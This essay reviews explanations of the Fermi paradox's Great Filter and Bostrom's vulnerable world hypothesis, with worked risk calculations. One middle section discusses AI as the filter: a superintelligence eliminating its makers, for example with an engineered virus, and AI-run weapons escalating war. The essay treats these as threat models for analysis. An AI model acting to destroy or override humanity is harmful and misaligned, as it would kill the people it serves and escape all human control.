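Out of 100 billion civilisations, a danger that destroyed 99 per cent would still leave a billion free to expand. The exceptions therefore matter more than the average civilisation. If one in a million is immune to a danger, that danger cannot reduce the number of civilisations by more than a factor of a million, even if it kills all the others.

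Several ordinary dangers might together stop nearly every civilisation, even if none could do so alone. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the filter may lie in the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe rather than in one lethal obstacle. Whether this could produce a late filter depends on how long civilisations remain exposed. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, a civilisation that needs 10,000 years to reach the stars has about a 1 in 500 million chance of getting there. If it needs only 200 years, its chance is 67 per cent. To stop all but one in 10¹¹ civilisations within 200 years, the combined hazard rate would have to be about 13 per cent a year. The rate would also have to be that high almost everywhere, because the safest civilisations would account for nearly all the survivors.

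### Discoveries and accidents

Some civilisations would escape asteroids and supervolcanoes by luck, so Bostrom looks for the filter in technological discoveries instead. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and any civilisation that tries to reach the stars will need much of the same knowledge. If some of that knowledge is lethal, they could all discover it at about the same stage of development.

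Turchin and Yampolskiy add that the danger must come as a surprise, because some civilisations that foresaw it would avoid it. One of Bostrom's examples is a particle collider that creates strangelets, hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. A hidden danger of this kind would fit the conditions well, but that is not evidence that one exists.

### War, disease and ecological failure

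Alexander (2014) argues in *Don't fear the Filter* that nuclear war and global warming are unlikely filters because too many civilisations would survive them. In a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Great Filter*, he says warming might kill 100 million civilisations in every billion, or even 900 million, but not 999,999,999. Some would notice the problem in time, or reach space before it became severe.

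To stop nearly every civilisation, nuclear war would also have to prevent recovery forever, since a civilisation that rebuilds can try again. Some species may never divide into rival armed states.

Engineered pandemics could kill a whole species without leaving a trace visible from another star, and the knowledge of how to make a pathogen is hard to erase. But the danger depends heavily on biology. A species that lived in scattered groups with little contact, or whose members varied greatly in their body chemistry, would be much harder to wipe out. A pandemic would also leave machines untouched, so it would have to strike before a civilisation built machines that could spread on their own. Engineered pandemics may be a serious danger to humanity, but they are a doubtful explanation for the deaths of billions of unrelated species.

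### Falling birth rates

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes low birth rates as a filter that requires no disaster. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan expects the average to settle at around 1.35. In his model, the world's population then falls to 10 million by about 2550 and to 10,000 by about 3000. If the average settled at 0.6 instead, the population would reach 10,000 in 2434.

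Dougan thinks the same could happen to any species that is no longer threatened by predators, has technology that keeps infants alive, can control its own reproduction, and lives well enough that other pursuits compete with having children. He argues that evolution and technological progress would tend to bring about all four conditions. Even before such a species died out, it might have too few engineers and workers to launch an interstellar mission.

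Falling birth rates could easily end a civilisation without leaving anything visible, but they would probably not stop nearly every civilisation. Birth rates vary between communities, and the communities that keep having children make up a growing share of the population. Ten thousand people whose numbers grew by 2 per cent a year would have about 200 million descendants after 500 years. Dougan argues against hopes of a recovery on the grounds that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling trend, but national averages over a few decades are weak evidence of what every subgroup will do for a thousand years. A slow decline would also leave a civilisation centuries to send out machines.

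Dougan's argument therefore requires the machines to stop as well. He suggests that they never become conscious and that they stop operating once their makers are gone, since otherwise we would see them colonising the galaxy. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself and travel, any more than a bacterium does. His inference also assumes that many civilisations have built such machines, which is in dispute.

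### Artificial intelligence before other planets

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett has made the most detailed case for artificial intelligence as the filter, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024). He expects artificial superintelligence, which would far surpass human abilities, within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. Progress in AI depends mainly on computation and data, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. Space settlement has to overcome limits on energy and materials, a harsh environment and the frailty of living bodies.

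While all the members of a civilisation live on one planet, a single failure could kill them all. Garrett describes two ways AI might cause this. Rival groups could put AI in charge of weapons before it becomes superintelligent, and its rapid decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligent system might find its makers a nuisance and eliminate them, for example by releasing an engineered virus. He expects other civilisations, like ours, to develop AI before they can settle other planets, and to misjudge the danger in the same way.

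Garrett estimates that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they start using radio. Under optimistic assumptions, about one new civilisation that can communicate by radio appears in our galaxy every hundred years, so only one or two would exist at any time. That would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

Garrett's argument does not explain why the galaxy is unsettled. If one new civilisation arose per century, about 100 million would have arisen over ten billion years. If just one in a million of them had handled AI safely, a hundred civilisations could have settled the galaxy. The argument works only if the same sequence of events ends in ruin practically every time, and Garrett's only example is humanity, which has not completed that sequence.

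AI is a stronger candidate than the others in one respect. A civilisation could reach the stars without nuclear weapons, but may find it very hard to do so without advanced AI. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that a self-replicating probe needs fairly capable AI to work.

### If the AI survives its makers

The main objection to AI as the Great Filter is that an AI that destroyed its makers could keep expanding without them. According to the EA Forum, Katja Grace first raised this objection in 2010. An AI that eliminated its makers to use their resources would have reason to seek more elsewhere, and it could make long journeys without air or food. Its expansion should be as visible as its makers' would have been. Garrett himself describes machine civilisations as especially well suited to space travel.

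The empty sky is weak support for taking the risk of building a self-improving AI. Miller and Felton, quoted by Turchin and Yampolskiy, wrote in 2017 that the Fermi paradox should make us slightly more willing to try, because the failed attempts of others would have left traces in the sky and we see none. But the sky would look just as empty if no civilisation within view had ever built such an AI, or if AIs expanded so fast that their light reached us only shortly before they did. An AI that killed everyone on Earth and then filled the galaxy would also be a catastrophe for humanity, even though it could not be the Great Filter.

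AI could still be the Great Filter if the machines were destroyed along with their makers. In The Conversation, Garrett imagines nations handing military power to competing AI systems, which then destroy civilisation and themselves. This would leave a silent planet, but the war would have to destroy the machines nearly every time, so this theory has the same weakness as the nuclear war theory.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in May 2026 that AI might instead remove the desire to expand. As Sergey Ivliev describes the argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, civilisations become too complex for their members to run, so they hand more decisions to AI. If they wanted to settle the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would have no reason to do it.

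Ivliev accepts that AI might reject an empire but thinks it would still want backups. He compares the cost of sending probes with the value of insuring against a disaster at home. Probes are worth sending if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation living in one place, *V* is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and *c* is the cost of the probes as a share of its energy budget. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. By launching one such probe a year, a civilisation could reach some 10,000 star systems within 100 light years over a programme of 10,000 years. The cost is so small that even a slight risk at home would justify it.

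This calculation leaves out the danger from the probes themselves. Self-copying machines might malfunction or become rivals, and a cautious AI could see that as the biggest drawback. Ivliev replies that civilisations could strictly limit the copying or send probes that do not copy themselves. Some AIs might still refuse to send any, but Popov's explanation requires practically all of them to refuse, whatever their goals. Ivliev has the stronger argument because he needs only a few civilisations to value a backup.

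Ivliev concludes that the filter probably stops civilisations before they can run self-sustaining industry in space. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from that stage. This puts the filter slightly later than Garrett does, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be misaligned AI, war or something else.

### Silence without destruction

Popov's civilisations survive but stay at home. A civilisation could also halt permanently because it bans the technologies it would need or loses the ability to develop them. Or it could expand so quietly that we haven't noticed. Ellery argues that it would be hard to tell whether self-replicating probes had mined an asteroid, because the results would resemble those of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual isotope ratios that nuclear reactors would have left.

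Garrett has since proposed that civilisations may outgrow our ability to detect them. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that we can detect a technology from the time it becomes strong enough until it has improved by a factor of a million, when something unrecognisable replaces it. If technology grows exponentially, the time for which a civilisation remains detectable is

*τ* = ln(1,000,000) / *α*

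where *α* is the growth rate. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, so the detectable period is roughly twenty times the doubling time.

| Time for technology to double | Detectable period |
|---|---|
| 100 years | about 2,000 years |
| 25 years | about 500 years |
| 5 years | about 100 years |
| 1 year | about 20 years |

The factor of a million is a guess, but even a factor of 10¹⁵ would make the periods only two and a half times as long. The assumption of steady exponential growth matters more, and Garrett acknowledges that old infrastructure, political limits on technology or long-lived beacons could keep a civilisation detectable for much longer. His model also explains missing radio signals better than missing colonies, because a civilisation that stopped using radio could still have taken apart its neighbouring stars.

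Garrett's two papers show that we can infer little from the silence about what happened to a civilisation. Both use the same optimistic version of the Drake equation and arrive at one or two detectable civilisations in the galaxy. In the 2024 paper, a civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years, whereas in the 2025 paper it may last for aeons but we could detect it for only 100 to 200 years. A radio telescope would find nothing whether 100 million civilisations in the galaxy were dead or alive.

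From another star, a civilisation that destroyed itself looks the same as one that stopped at a safe level of technology, because neither has spread. Both outcomes leave the sky equally empty, so seeing an empty sky cannot change the odds between them. Someone who thought beforehand that civilisations were twice as likely to stop safely as to destroy themselves has no reason to change that estimate afterwards. An empty sky may raise the probability that nearly all civilisations stop somewhere, but we need other evidence to tell how many of them destroyed themselves.

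Closer observation could provide evidence of what stops civilisations. Ellery mentions searches for industrial pollutants in the atmospheres of distant planets, which might reveal a living civilisation that had stayed at home. Miller and Felton suggest looking for planets that physics experiments have destroyed. We would learn far more from finding several such civilisations or destroyed planets than we do from the silence.

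### Can precautions work against a late filter?

If a late filter destroys civilisations, many of its victims probably knew they were in danger. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), starting from a story used in decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, having known they would meet there.

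Shulman argues that a late filter would defeat our plans in a similar way. If almost no civilisation like ours goes on to colonise the stars, almost none adopts a strategy that works, so our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it will fail. To expect success, we would have to believe both that the strategy is very good and that hardly any other civilisation has tried it or anything equally good. Knowing about the Great Filter would not alone make us unusual enough.

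If *N* civilisations reached humanity's stage, a fraction *f* of them took a certain precaution, and a fraction *w* of those survived and expanded because of it, then at least *N* × *f* × *w* civilisations expanded. We see none, so this number cannot be much more than one. If *N* is 100 million and one civilisation in ten took the precaution, it can have worked at most about once in 10 million attempts. If it worked half the time, no more than about one civilisation in 50 million can have tried it.

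Shulman's reasoning is sound if a lethal late filter exists, but we don't know that one does. In the earlier calculation with Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges, the probability of a lethal filter was 12 per cent and the total risk of catastrophe was 27 per cent. A precaution that does nothing against a lethal filter but halves the one-in-six risk in a passable future would still reduce the total risk to 19 per cent. Precautions get nearly all their value from the possibility that no lethal filter exists, and Shulman's argument does not reduce that value.

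The argument also doesn't justify doing nothing. Many civilisations must have ignored the danger or reacted too late, so inaction has failed at least as thoroughly as any common precaution. Shulman himself acknowledges that a strategy might improve our chances even if we remained almost certain to fail.

His conclusion applies only to strategies that both prevent disaster and lead to colonisation. If some civilisations survive but never expand, ordinary precautions may have saved millions of them, and we would not be able to tell from Earth.

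Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest escaping the filter by acting unpredictably. If every sensible plan leads to the same trap, humanity could use a random number generator to decide which technologies to develop and which to abandon. They estimate the chance of success at about one in *N*, where *N* is the number of civilisations that have already died. If *N* were 100, humanity would need about seven random yes-or-no choices and would have at best a 1 per cent chance of survival. If the strategy worked much better than that, some earlier civilisation would have survived by using it and we would see the results. They also recognise that if every civilisation acted at random, the resulting bad choices could themselves be the filter.

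With 100 million dead civilisations, the chance would be one in 100 million. To get that chance, humanity would have to stop choosing technologies on their merits, which could be disastrous in a passable future. Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that randomising makes sense only for people who are sure the other explanations of the Fermi paradox are false.

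## Is there a level of technology at which catastrophe becomes the default?

Even people who have never wondered about aliens can fear that humanity will one day invent something it cannot handle. According to EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguably voiced an early version of this fear in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom turned it into a precise claim about the technologies humanity might discover and the institutions it will have at the time.

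### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, while grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. Most of the balls so far have been white, and he considers their combined effect on human life overwhelmingly positive. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot un-invent a technology. European ships and weapons were arguably a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them.

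The urn is a simplification, because inventors often have some idea of what they are about to find, and one invention tends to lead to others. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that technological development is nothing like a random draw, because new technologies grow out of older ones in steps that engineers can explain, which might let people map the dangerous paths in advance. If he is right, humanity may be able to avoid a black ball, though the technology it represents would still be possible.

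### The exact hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of the **semi-anarchic default condition**. Bostrom uses this name for a world with three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
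- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
- **Widely varied motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Today's world has all three. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and the same failure could mean the loss of a city if a single murderer had the means to destroy one.

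Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world output by 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

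Bostrom sets the bar for devastation well below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes to the world's institutions, and he thinks a disaster of this size would. A civilisation could therefore cross a devastation threshold and recover, so the hypothesis would not explain the Great Silence even if it were true of every civilisation. He also defines a stronger version, in which the default outcome is existential catastrophe. An argument for the weaker version may give little support to the stronger one.

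The hypothesis does not specify a date or a technology. The dangerous capabilities could come from several inventions together, and Bostrom counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion.

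Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery on their own, and before long any inventive science student could have built a bomb.

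Governments could then try to control the materials. They could not get rid of metal, but they might ban glass production and seize batteries, although broken glass would lie around for a long time. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. The danger returns when the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and generators.

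Nuclear weapons are hard to make because fissile material is hard to obtain, not because of the energy they release. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity, while the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's dollars. Before the 1930s, nobody could have known that nuclear weapons would require a material so hard to obtain.

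Nielsen also imagines a planet where destruction might be easy under the real laws of physics. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and is covered in magnesium dust, with a thin protective coating on each grain. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Once they know enough chemistry to make oxygen and a very hot spark, one of them could set the dust alight. Burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire would sustain itself and spread. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. Even if they supported him, the example would show only that some planets could be this fragile, not whether Earth is.

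Nielsen argues that such an easy catastrophe could be possible on Earth even though it has never happened by chance, because chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. No natural process on Earth ever assembled an atomic bomb, for example, but people who understand the physics can search directly for dangerous arrangements. This is his answer to the common objection that such a catastrophe would already have happened if it were possible.

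### Four types of vulnerability

In the easy nukes scenario, people who want to destroy things bring down civilisation. Bostrom describes three other routes to devastation that don't require anyone to want it.

**Type 1 ("easy nukes").** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. A technology that does more damage per attack can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not count as a vulnerability. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years. Some groups would probably try, since both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo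 sought nuclear and biological weapons.

**Type 2a ("safe first strike").** A few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because the other could not find all its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped retaliation. In a crisis, both sides would then have been afraid to wait, and even two governments that wanted peace could have ended up in a nuclear war.

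**Type 2b ("worse global warming").** Many people each do something slightly harmful for ordinary reasons, and the total effect is devastating. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might be heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three, even though no single driver or factory would make a noticeable difference. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person part of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt enough people.

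In a **Type 0** vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. For example, a particle collider might destroy the Earth by creating strangelets. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake. A vulnerability is Type 0 if even well-coordinated people would go ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. If they knew of a 1 per cent risk and took it only because an enemy might get there first, as the builders of the first atomic bomb might have done, the vulnerability would be closer to Type 2a.

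A police force that could stop every lone attacker would protect against Type 1 but do little to keep two frightened states from attacking each other. So evidence that one type is under control should not reassure us much about the others.

### How a threshold can arrive gradually

The image of a black ball suggests a single fateful invention. But a civilisation can also reach a devastation threshold as a dangerous ability becomes cheaper and more people acquire it. For a Type 1 vulnerability, the relevant quantity is

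successful attacks expected per year = people with the ability × share of them who form the motive each year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that 10,000 people are able to make a devastating pathogen, one in a million of them decides to do so each year, and half of all attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year. Over a century this adds up to 0.5, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. If the ability spreads to a million people and nothing else changes, the expected number rises to 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one success reaches 92 per cent within five years.

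| People with the ability | Successes expected per year | Chance of at least one in five years | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.5% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 22% | over 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 92% | practically 100% |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that one successful attack is enough to devastate civilisation. With easy nukes, it would take hundreds of successful attacks, because each attacker destroys one city, but far more people would have the ability. If 400 million people had it, the same shares would result in 200 destroyed cities a year.

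Catastrophe becomes the default gradually, not on a particular day. Suppose that 10,000 people can make the pathogen at first, and that their number doubles every five years. The chance that somebody has already succeeded passes one half after about 22 years, when about 200,000 people have the ability. Over that time, the technology may have changed only by becoming cheaper and easier to learn.

The share of people with the motive is the least certain number. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. His figure is a fixed share of the population, whereas the calculation above assumes that new people form the motive every year. If motives never changed, and the same 10,000 people held the ability for the whole century, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that even one of them wanted to use it.

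Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual changes, and that totalitarian rule increases it by driving some of its victims to despise humanity. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is a suggestion for research rather than a finding. If he is right, repression meant to prevent attacks could lead more people to attempt them. Surveillance that halved each attempt's chance of success would not reduce the expected number of successful attacks if it also doubled the number of people who tried.

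Reducing the number of would-be attackers may lower the risk less than we might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and halving the group matters only when that number falls between the new total and the old one. If there are a thousand attackers, for example, cutting them to 500 changes little if one is enough, and civilisation was already safe from them if it takes a million. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the number required is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving matters in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

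### How vulnerabilities open and close

A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous capability. It closes when people can afford protection that keeps the damage to an acceptable level, or when they lose the capability. A stockpile of finished weapons could outlast the factories that made them, so losing the knowledge is not always enough. If no protection is possible and people keep the capability, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons.

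Institutions can also stabilise the world while a vulnerability remains. For example, a weapon may still work, but the police catch every attacker, or states keep an agreement not to use it. The hypothesis therefore does not imply that civilisation is doomed.

In the pathogen example, better vaccines and air filtration could close the vulnerability by lowering each attempt's chance of success. If that chance fell from one half to one in a thousand, a million capable people would produce 0.001 successes a year, a fifth of what 10,000 people produced at the start. The risk then depends on how long this protection takes to arrive. If the million already have the ability, the chance of devastation is 39 per cent with a one-year delay and 92 per cent, as in the table, with a five-year delay.

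### Is the hypothesis true?

Bostrom treats this as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He shows how a devastation threshold could exist but does not estimate how likely one is.

We can't answer this question from history. Humanity has survived its inventions so far, as we would expect if there were no black balls, but also if they were rare or required more advanced science. Scholars disagree even about how likely nuclear war has been. Bostrom cites an estimate by Lundgren, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding it. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe that the danger was always very low.

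Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology humanity might ever develop. Even a disaster would not prove that disaster had been almost inevitable. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which is roughly that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if its institutions stay much as they are. Both hypotheses would be true in a world where technology leads to devastation but not to extinction.

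Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the world is friendly and refuse to discuss the alternative. That criticism is fair. The thought experiment undermines the assumption that mass destruction must be difficult, but it is not evidence that anything like easy nukes remains to be discovered.

### Harmless inventions that add up

The risk analyst David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could collapse even without inventing a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As useful technologies accumulate, each comes to depend on many others, until one failure can bring down the whole system. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes practically certain.

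Suppose that a system has *N* parts, needs all of them, and part *i* fails independently in a given year with probability *Fᵢ*. The chance that the system fails that year is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

If a system needs every part to work and each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a one-part system fails once in a hundred years on average, while a system with a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance of failing in any given year. Manheim contrasts an old family farm, which needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern one that relies on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. The old farm could also borrow from its neighbours, because their troubles rarely came at the same time.

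Companies often don't know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Going back to an older technology may be impossible once the equipment is gone and the workers who understood it have left. Manheim also argues that companies are likely to spend too little on preventing a wider collapse, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, however much everyone else would lose. Moderate spending on safety may even make things worse, because rarer failures give people time to build larger and more tangled systems before the next failure.

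The argument depends on several assumptions, and Manheim says which discoveries would refute it. Fragility would stop growing if new technologies in critical areas such as food and transport favoured robustness over efficiency, if resources became so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to find weaknesses before they caused failures. Total collapse also requires failures that spread or happen together in systems that nobody can replace with simpler ones.

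If each of the hundred parts had an independent backup with the same 1 per cent failure rate, the system's chance of failing would drop from 63 per cent a year to about 1 per cent. This reduction depends on the backups being independent, and the example of the paint suppliers shows that they may not be. But Manheim's examples are disruptions that industries recovered from, far short of a billion deaths. He identifies a plausible way to reach a devastation threshold but doesn't show that civilisation is close to one.

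His hypothesis is also compatible with Bostrom's. The companies that spend too little on safety resemble the polluters of Type 2b, since each adds slightly to a shared danger for ordinary reasons. Manheim adds that inventions can be safe individually and dangerous together, so checking each invention separately would not be enough. Catching people with destructive motives wouldn't help either, because his account involves no such people.

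### Objections to treating survival as a security problem

Other critics are more concerned with how people might act on the hypothesis than with rebutting it. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) agrees that threats to human survival belong in security policy, but warns that treating them as matters of national security could make them worse. In the safe first strike scenario, for example, each state endangers everyone by trying to protect itself. Sears proposes protecting humankind as a whole through mutual restraint and resilience. Bostrom accepts that stronger policing within states might make conflict between them more dangerous.

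In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) are wary even of protecting humankind as a whole, because somebody has to decide what "humanity" needs, and powerful states may present their own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Governments claim exceptional powers against threats. If they could claim the same powers against anything that might one day become a threat, the emergency would never end. They see Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where this leads, because he discusses worldwide surveillance as a remedy.

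Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose more extreme measures are meant for a world that turns out to need them. Bostrom also declines to judge whether such measures would be desirable overall. The objection does not bear on whether a devastation threshold exists, because a danger can be real even if the powers meant to prevent it are abused.

Hobson and Corry warn that adding all people together hides who is exposed to a danger and who produces it, and this part of the criticism does apply to the definitions. A disaster that killed everyone in South America, about 5 per cent of the world's population, could fall below Bostrom's threshold. A world could therefore count as safe under the hypothesis while its technology destroyed whole societies.

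### Defences and institutions also advance

The most direct challenge to the hypothesis is that defences develop alongside dangerous technologies. Nielsen observes that fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Likewise, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. An invention's danger can therefore change after it is introduced, and a new beneficial invention can reduce the harm from earlier ones that have both benefits and harms.

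Bostrom's own examples include some successes. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, which made striking first less tempting. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Neither success required a world government or the surveillance of entire populations.

The hypothesis is about what happens if the world stays semi-anarchic, so it is false if protective technology always keeps danger low in such a world. It may still be true if humanity avoids devastation only by transforming its institutions. Modest reforms such as the Montreal Protocol leave the semi-anarchic condition in place, so if reforms of that size are always enough to prevent devastation, there is no devastation threshold.

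The hypothesis is vague about how large a change would count as leaving that condition, so after any narrow escape a defender could say that civilisation had changed enough. We should hold the hypothesis to Bostrom's informal version, which requires "historically unprecedented" policing or global governance, so that it can be refuted.

Bostrom doubts that ordinary progress will always be enough to prevent catastrophe. Some weapons may be far easier to build than to defend against, even with the best technology physics allows. International agreements can take decades, and the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament although both accepted that the danger was real. By contrast, a blogger might turn a published laboratory result into instructions for mass destruction within a week. Timing is less of a problem for general defences such as better air filters, which people can install before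 anyone knows which pathogen is coming.

Defences that only keep pace with the threat are not enough either. In the pathogen example, suppose that the number of capable people doubles every five years while better protection halves the chance of success over the same period. The expected number of successes stays at 0.005 a year, which gives a 39 per cent chance of devastation in each century. If protection instead cuts the chance of success by three quarters every five years, the expected number of successes a year halves every five years. The expected total over all future time is then about 0.036, which leaves a 96 per cent chance that no attack ever succeeds.

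## Does the danger keep rising with technology, or does it rise and then fall?

A growing danger is temporary if protection against it grows faster, but if protection only keeps pace, a civilisation stays exposed for ever. Many people who think about humanity's long-term future hope that the dangers of technology as a whole will be temporary. They call the present a **time of perils**, a limited period of high existential risk after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there.

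The astronomer Carl Sagan made this view famous. According to the essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, he thought that humanity's growing power to reshape the world raises the danger, while wiser government reduces it. The philosophers Derek Parfit, in 1984, and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), stressed how much depends on getting through such a period.

Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of destruction within a century equals a steady risk of about 0.18 per cent a year. The natural risk is less than 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 8,700 over a century. If both figures are right, human activity has raised the annual risk to at least 1,500 times its natural level. The natural figure is more reliable because it comes from a very long record of disasters and extinctions, while Ord's is one person's judgement about events that have never happened.

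If the risk stayed at Ord's rate, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting ten thousand. Anyone who accepts his estimate and still hopes for a very long future therefore has to believe that we are in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will later fall.

The hazard rate must also fall fast enough for indefinite survival to be possible. If it starts at 0.2 per cent a year and halves every century, the hazard summed over all future years levels off at about 0.29, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If it instead falls to a half of its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, the world keeps getting safer, but the chance of survival still approaches zero. It is 16 per cent after a million years and 4 per cent after a billion.

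### Going faster along a fixed path

If the present is dangerous and the future might be safe, it is natural to ask how quickly we should try to get there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A level can include dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. Technology passes through every level once, so they add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

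cumulative risk = sum over all levels of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there)

In their notation, cumulative risk is ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*, where *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology is advancing at that level. Because the hazard rate depends only on *A*, faster progress shortens the time spent at each level without changing the hazard rate there, so it cannot raise cumulative risk.

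If the present level of technology carries a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year and a safe level is 200 years away, the cumulative hazard is 0.2, so a civilisation has an 82 per cent chance of reaching safety. If it advances twice as fast at the same hazard rate, it needs only 100 years and its chance rises to 90 per cent. If it instead stays at the present level for 1,000 years, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving that long, and it would still need 200 years of progress at the original speed to reach the safe level.

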